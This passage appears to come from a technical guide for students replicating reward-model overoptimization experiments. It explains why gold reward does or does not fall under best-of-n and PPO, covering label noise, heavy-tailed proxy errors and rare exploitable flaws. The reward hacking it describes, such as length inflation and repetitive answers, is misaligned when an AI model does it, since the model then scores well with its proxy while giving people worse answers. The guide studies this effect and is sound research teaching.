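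The proxy may also be too similar to the gold reward model. If both come from the same pretrained model, they may share faults, and the gold reward model cannot penalize responses that exploit them. The student can check this by scoring the proxy's highest-ranked responses with an unrelated reward model. If those scores fall as n grows while the gold scores rise, the experiment needs a different gold reward model.

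A third possibility is that the proxy's errors are plain Gaussian noise, which, as the first section stated, cannot make gold reward fall at any n. The proof rests on a lemma from the original paper. Let X be the gold score and Z the proxy's error, so the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and normal, with variances σ² and τ², and shift both to have mean zero. Then the average gold score among responses with proxy score c is

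E[X | X + Z = c] = k·c, where k = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

Gao and colleagues get this from the standard formula for jointly normal variables, but a direct proof is short. Let W = X − k(X + Z), the part of the gold score that the proxy score does not predict. Its covariance with the proxy score is

σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0

W and X + Z are jointly normal and have zero covariance, so they are independent. W therefore averages zero at every proxy score, and X averages k·c when the proxy score is c.

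Best-of-n selects samples by proxy score alone, so the winner's expected gold score is k times its expected proxy score. The highest of n proxy scores rises on average with n, and the gold score rises with it.

The gold scores do not have to be normal if the noise is Gaussian. The slope of the average gold score against c is then the variance of gold scores at that c divided by τ², so it is never negative. The same formula holds approximately in the lemma's other case, where the gold scores are normal and the noise can have any shape within a narrow band.

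To test for Gaussian noise, the student plots the gain in gold reward against the gain in proxy reward at each n. If the noise is Gaussian and the gold scores are roughly normal, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. More samples will not help in that case. The proxy needs a systematic error, which the student could create by training it only on comparisons between short answers and then using it to score long ones.

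### Why consistent labels can hide the fall

Labels that vary too little can also remove the fall. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, then trained reward models from it on labels from three sources: human annotators; a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from different models and prompts, with 25 per cent of labels flipped; and GPT-4 with a single prompt at temperature zero. They measured how often the source that supplied the labels preferred the optimized policy's answers to those of a fixed OpenAI model.

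With human labels and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. With the single GPT-4 annotator, it never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels. GPT-4 was also far more consistent. A GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for humans and 43 per cent for the noisy pool.

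Further tests showed that the flipped labels were the main cause of the fall in win rates. Win rates kept rising with more samples when the 13 annotators labelled without flips. Among flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent, 25 per cent was the lowest at which win rates fell. Coste and colleagues cite these tests to explain why they also used noisy labels.

Gold reward fell in the original experiment even though the labels were perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not prevent overoptimization. The difference is most likely due to proxy strength. Dubois and colleagues started their proxies from a 7B model, more than twice the size of the largest original proxy. The original team also used a much larger n in best-of-n sampling. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying proxy size and label noise together. A student who sees no fall with clean labels and a strong proxy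 has therefore not contradicted the original result.

A quick check is to flip 25 per cent of the labels, retrain a proxy of the same size, and run it on the same pool. If gold reward now falls, the clean proxy was good enough to avoid a fall over this range of n. Flipping labels does real damage to the trained policy, though. Human judges preferred the PPO policy from the noisy labels to the reference model 43 per cent of the time, about the same as the 44 per cent before PPO, while the policy from the GPT-4 labels reached 50 per cent.

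### Gold reward is flat or falls at once

The student should first measure how often the proxy and the gold reward model agree on pairs from the response pool. With 1,000 pairs from different prompts, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 52 per cent agreement is indistinguishable from chance. A proxy near 50 per cent has learned nothing useful, often because it was trained on fewer comparisons than the threshold given in the previous section.

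Agreement well below 50 per cent points to swapped labels, for example because the dataset stores the rejected response first and the training code expects the preferred one there. Accuracy on the stored validation labels can hide the mistake, because those labels may be swapped too. Checking against gold scores from the pool avoids this problem.

The student can confirm a swap by multiplying every proxy score by −1 and rerunning the estimator. At n = 2 the gain changes sign exactly, so a loss of 0.25 becomes a gain of 0.25, because the two responses in a pair average to the pool's mean. At larger n the two curves are not mirror images, so the student should look at the whole reversed curve before deciding that a sign error is the only problem.

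A weak policy can also produce a flat curve. If it fails to attempt most tasks, or gives nearly the same answer every time, its samples differ too little for selection to improve the score much. To check for this, the student can sort the pool by gold score, as described earlier, to get the best achievable curve, and express that curve in units of the standard deviation over all prompts. If even this curve hardly rises, the policy is the problem. Using the standard deviation within prompts would hide the problem, because that unit shrinks when the answers to each prompt score alike. More fine-tuning on demonstrations and a higher sampling temperature both help. Dubois and colleagues sampled at 1.0 for best-of-n, compared with 0.7 for their other methods, because the extra diversity was useful.

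Sometimes the average is flat because large gains on some prompts cancel large losses on others. A histogram of the gains per prompt at n = 16 will show this. If the losses come mainly from one kind of prompt, such as short factual questions, the student can report that group separately.

With PPO, performance may peak before the first checkpoint. Dubois and colleagues found that it peaked after 40 to 80 steps, so a curve starting at step 150 would show only the decline. An early peak is plausible for small models, since the 1B model in the direct alignment experiments declined almost immediately. A short rerun with a checkpoint every 10 steps would show whether there was an early peak.

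### Gold reward drops suddenly and then levels off

This shape suggests that the proxy greatly overrates responses with a rare flaw. In the following illustrative simulation, 0.2 per cent of responses have a flaw that always puts them at the top of the proxy ranking. Best-of-n selects a flawed response whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.998^n. Among the other responses, gold and proxy scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6.

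The table shows gold reward when flawed responses are harmful, with a gold score one standard deviation below average, and when their gold score is average.

| n | d | Flawed response selected | Gold reward, harmful flaw | Gold reward, average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 2% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 12% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 128 | 1.96 | 23% | 0.98 | 1.20 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 40% | 0.62 | 1.02 |
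| 512 | 2.29 | 64% | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 1,024 | 2.44 | 87% | −0.62 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 2.57 | 98% | −0.95 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 2.71 | over 99.9% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

With the harmful flaw, gold reward peaks near n = 50, drops steeply and settles at −1. A parabola fits this curve badly. Fitting the published formula to powers of two from n = 2 to n = 4,096 gives alpha = 1.95 and beta = 0.85. The fitted curve peaks near n = 9 and is off by up to 0.44. The fitted alpha also exceeds the theoretical limit on the early slope, about 1.41, which suggests that the formula is wrong for these data.

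The position of the step shows how common the flaw is. If a fraction q of responses has the flaw, best-of-n selects a flawed response half the time at n = 0.69/q, which is about 350 here. Raising that rate from 10 to 90 per cent always takes about a 22-fold increase in n, so a much wider step probably involves several flaws, or one whose frequency differs between prompts.

To find the flaw, the student reads the responses selected at the largest n and looks for a feature they share. The student can then use a simple filter to remove every response with that feature from the pool. If the gold-reward curve keeps rising after filtering, the flaw caused the drop. The student should report both curves, but give alpha and beta only for the filtered one.

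Gold reward falls more smoothly when the flaw comes in degrees, and length is a common example. In the human-preference runs of Dubois and colleagues, even a modest n of 16 roughly doubled the average answer length under best-of-n, from 278 characters to about 565. Plotting mean length and gold reward against n shows whether the fall begins where answers become unusually long.

Khalaf and colleagues deliberately constructed a smooth case. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the gold reward, except in a top band of proxy scores, where gold reward fell linearly as the proxy score rose. Gold reward climbed and then collapsed as n increased. With only 5 per cent of responses in the band, by about n = 50 plain best-of-n was already noticeably worse than a more cautious selection rule. This is expected because, at n = 50, the chance of selecting a response from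 the band is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent.

They also give a way to locate the peak without fitting a formula. At the peak,

∫ g(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

At the peak, gold score is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the proxy quantile among the responses that best-of-n selects. Past the peak the correlation is negative, so responses that the proxy ranks higher tend to be worse. This test works for both step-shaped and parabolic curves, but the estimate is at least as noisy as the top of the response pool.

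### Gold reward returns to its starting value

In the table's last column, the flaw is unrelated to quality, and gold reward returns to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the same thing happens when the proxy's error is independent of the gold score and heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

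Their result concerns responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t, which either a high gold score or a large error can help a response do. If the error has a heavy enough tail, and the gold score a sufficiently lighter one, nearly all responses above a very high threshold pass because of a very large error. A somewhat better gold score then barely changes a response's chance of passing, because the tail of the error is so flat at that height. The responses that pass therefore have gold scores similar to those of responses in general, and their average gold score returns to its starting value as t grows.

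If the error is independent and very light-tailed, as Gaussian noise is, and gold scores have no upper bound, the average gold score above the threshold instead grows without limit.

If the proxy's error is independent of the gold score, best-of-n's expected gold reward can fall back to zero but not below it, whatever the error's distribution. Raising a response's gold score raises its proxy score by the same amount, which can't lower its chance of winning. The winner's expected gold score is therefore at least the average, which is zero on this scale. A measured gold reward that ends below zero by more than its bootstrap error shows that the proxy's error depends on the gold score.

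Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the 7B model overrated, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

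They infer from this that error in the original experiment was probably light-tailed, and that gold reward fell because the errors depended on quality. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible, including heavier tails in OpenAI's unpublished reward models.

A student can check directly for heavy tails in the proxy's errors by fitting a straight line that predicts proxy score from gold score within each prompt, then examining the largest residuals. Among 4,096 normal residuals, the largest is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so one at 10 standard deviations would be strong evidence of a heavier tail. Limiting the range of the proxy score protects a PPO run from such values, but it doesn't change which responses best-of-n selects if the ranking stays the same.

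### A fall when gold reward is correctness

Small, informal experiments with mathematics problems show how curves look when gold reward is whether the final answer is right. Zephyr, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. A classifier learned from about 15,000 pairs to distinguish reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones. Best-of-n then selected solutions to 1,000 other problems by classifier score. Other runs used Pythia models and a 7B DeepSeek mathematics model. As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell, though not for every combination of models.

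This proxy was trained on correctness, unlike the public reward models in Yu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment. The curve can therefore fall even without a mismatch between what people prefer and what is correct.

One variation makes the proxy slightly adversarial by adding a stronger judge's score, with a small negative weight, to the weak classifier's score. When the weak classifier scores two answers almost equally, the proxy then picks the worse one. Even a tiny weight reduced correctness substantially, while the weak classifier's score hardly changed.

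### The curve is jagged

A best-of-n curve from a single response pool should look smooth even when it is wrong, because neighbouring points share most of their data. With 200 prompts, a standard error of 0.07 at each point and a correlation of 0.93 between neighbours, the difference between neighbouring points has a standard error of 0.07 × √(2 × (1 − 0.93)), or about 0.026. Repeated jumps of 0.1 or more suggest that the code draws new samples for each n, or plots the single winner instead of the weighted average.

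On a single prompt, the gold score of the selected answer can change irregularly as n increases. For the riddle in the original paper's appendix, tabulated in the first section, it changed by 0.51, 0.50, −0.64, −0.18, 0.61 and 0.28. No parabola fits those scores. If jumps of about 0.5 occur independently on each prompt, averaging over 400 prompts reduces them to about 0.025, which produces a smooth curve even though no individual prompt follows it. Gao and colleagues still mention occasional outliers in the averages for proxies with very few parameters or very little data.

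The student can check whether a bump is real by splitting the prompts into random halves and plotting a curve for each. A bump that appears in only one half comes from having too few prompts. If the halves agree except at the largest n, the pool has too few responses for those points. The student can check this by splitting each prompt's responses into two smaller pools, whose curves should then disagree at the largest n.

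When the variation is between proxies, each proxy gives a smooth curve, but one peaks at n = 30 and another keeps rising. Adding prompts will not remove this difference, so the remedy is to train more proxies and show every curve along with the average.

For PPO, a jagged curve may mean that training has collapsed. In a collapse, proxy reward usually drops along with gold reward, which does not happen in overoptimization, and the KL divergence often jumps. Strange text alone does not prove a collapse, because overoptimization can also produce it. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy from Coste and colleagues kept repeating that the airport is a major hub, and they attribute such answers to a proxy that rewards length. After a real collapse, the student should repeat the run with a lower learning rate and leave the damaged checkpoints out of the fit.

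### Failed or inconclusive?

A replication fails if the data rule out the predicted result, and is inconclusive if the data fit both the predicted result and its absence. To tell these apart, the student has to write down the predicted fall, estimated for instance from a pilot run, before looking at the gold scores.

Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted fall is 0.20 gold standard deviations. A measured fall of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.08, which excludes the prediction, so the replication failed. A measured fall of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.09 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.26, which includes both zero and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive even though the measured fall is larger.

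The absence of a fall is informative only if the experiment could have produced one. The proxy must beat chance, and n must extend well past the predicted peak. Testing one proxy is also not enough. If half of all proxies of this kind would show a fall, there is still a one in eight chance that none of three picked at random would show one.

The student also needs evidence that the code can detect a fall in gold score. Coste and colleagues released a pool of 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues reused this pool with 44M proxies, which they trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without flipped labels, and with four seeds per setting. A student can do the same with a few hundred of the prompts, without generating any text or running the 7B gold reward model. If a proxy trained with 25 per cent of labels flipped produces a fall on the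 public pool but a comparable proxy produces none on the student's own pool, the cause is probably the policy, the prompts or the gold reward model. If neither produces a fall, the code is the first thing to check.

| What the curve does | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still rises at the largest n | Range too short | Gold score falls in the top bands of proxy rank | More samples or a weaker proxy |
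| Rises throughout | Gaussian noise | Gold gain is proportional to proxy gain | Give the proxy a systematic error |
| Rises throughout | Gold reward model shares the proxy's faults | An unrelated reward model shows a fall | Change the gold reward model |
| Stays flat | Proxy near chance | About 50% agreement on pairs from the pool | More comparisons |
| Stays flat | Weak policy | Sorting by gold score hardly helps | Fine-tune, or raise the temperature |
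| Falls at once | Swapped labels | Reversed proxy scores give a rise | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Drops, then levels off | Rare exploit | The curve rises after filtering | Report both curves |
| Returns to zero | Extreme errors unrelated to quality | Very large residuals | Limit the proxy's range in PPO |
| Zigzags | Too few prompts, or new samples for each n | Random halves disagree | More prompts and the pooled estimator |
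| Drops abruptly in PPO | Training collapse | Proxy reward drops too | Lower the learning rate and rerun |
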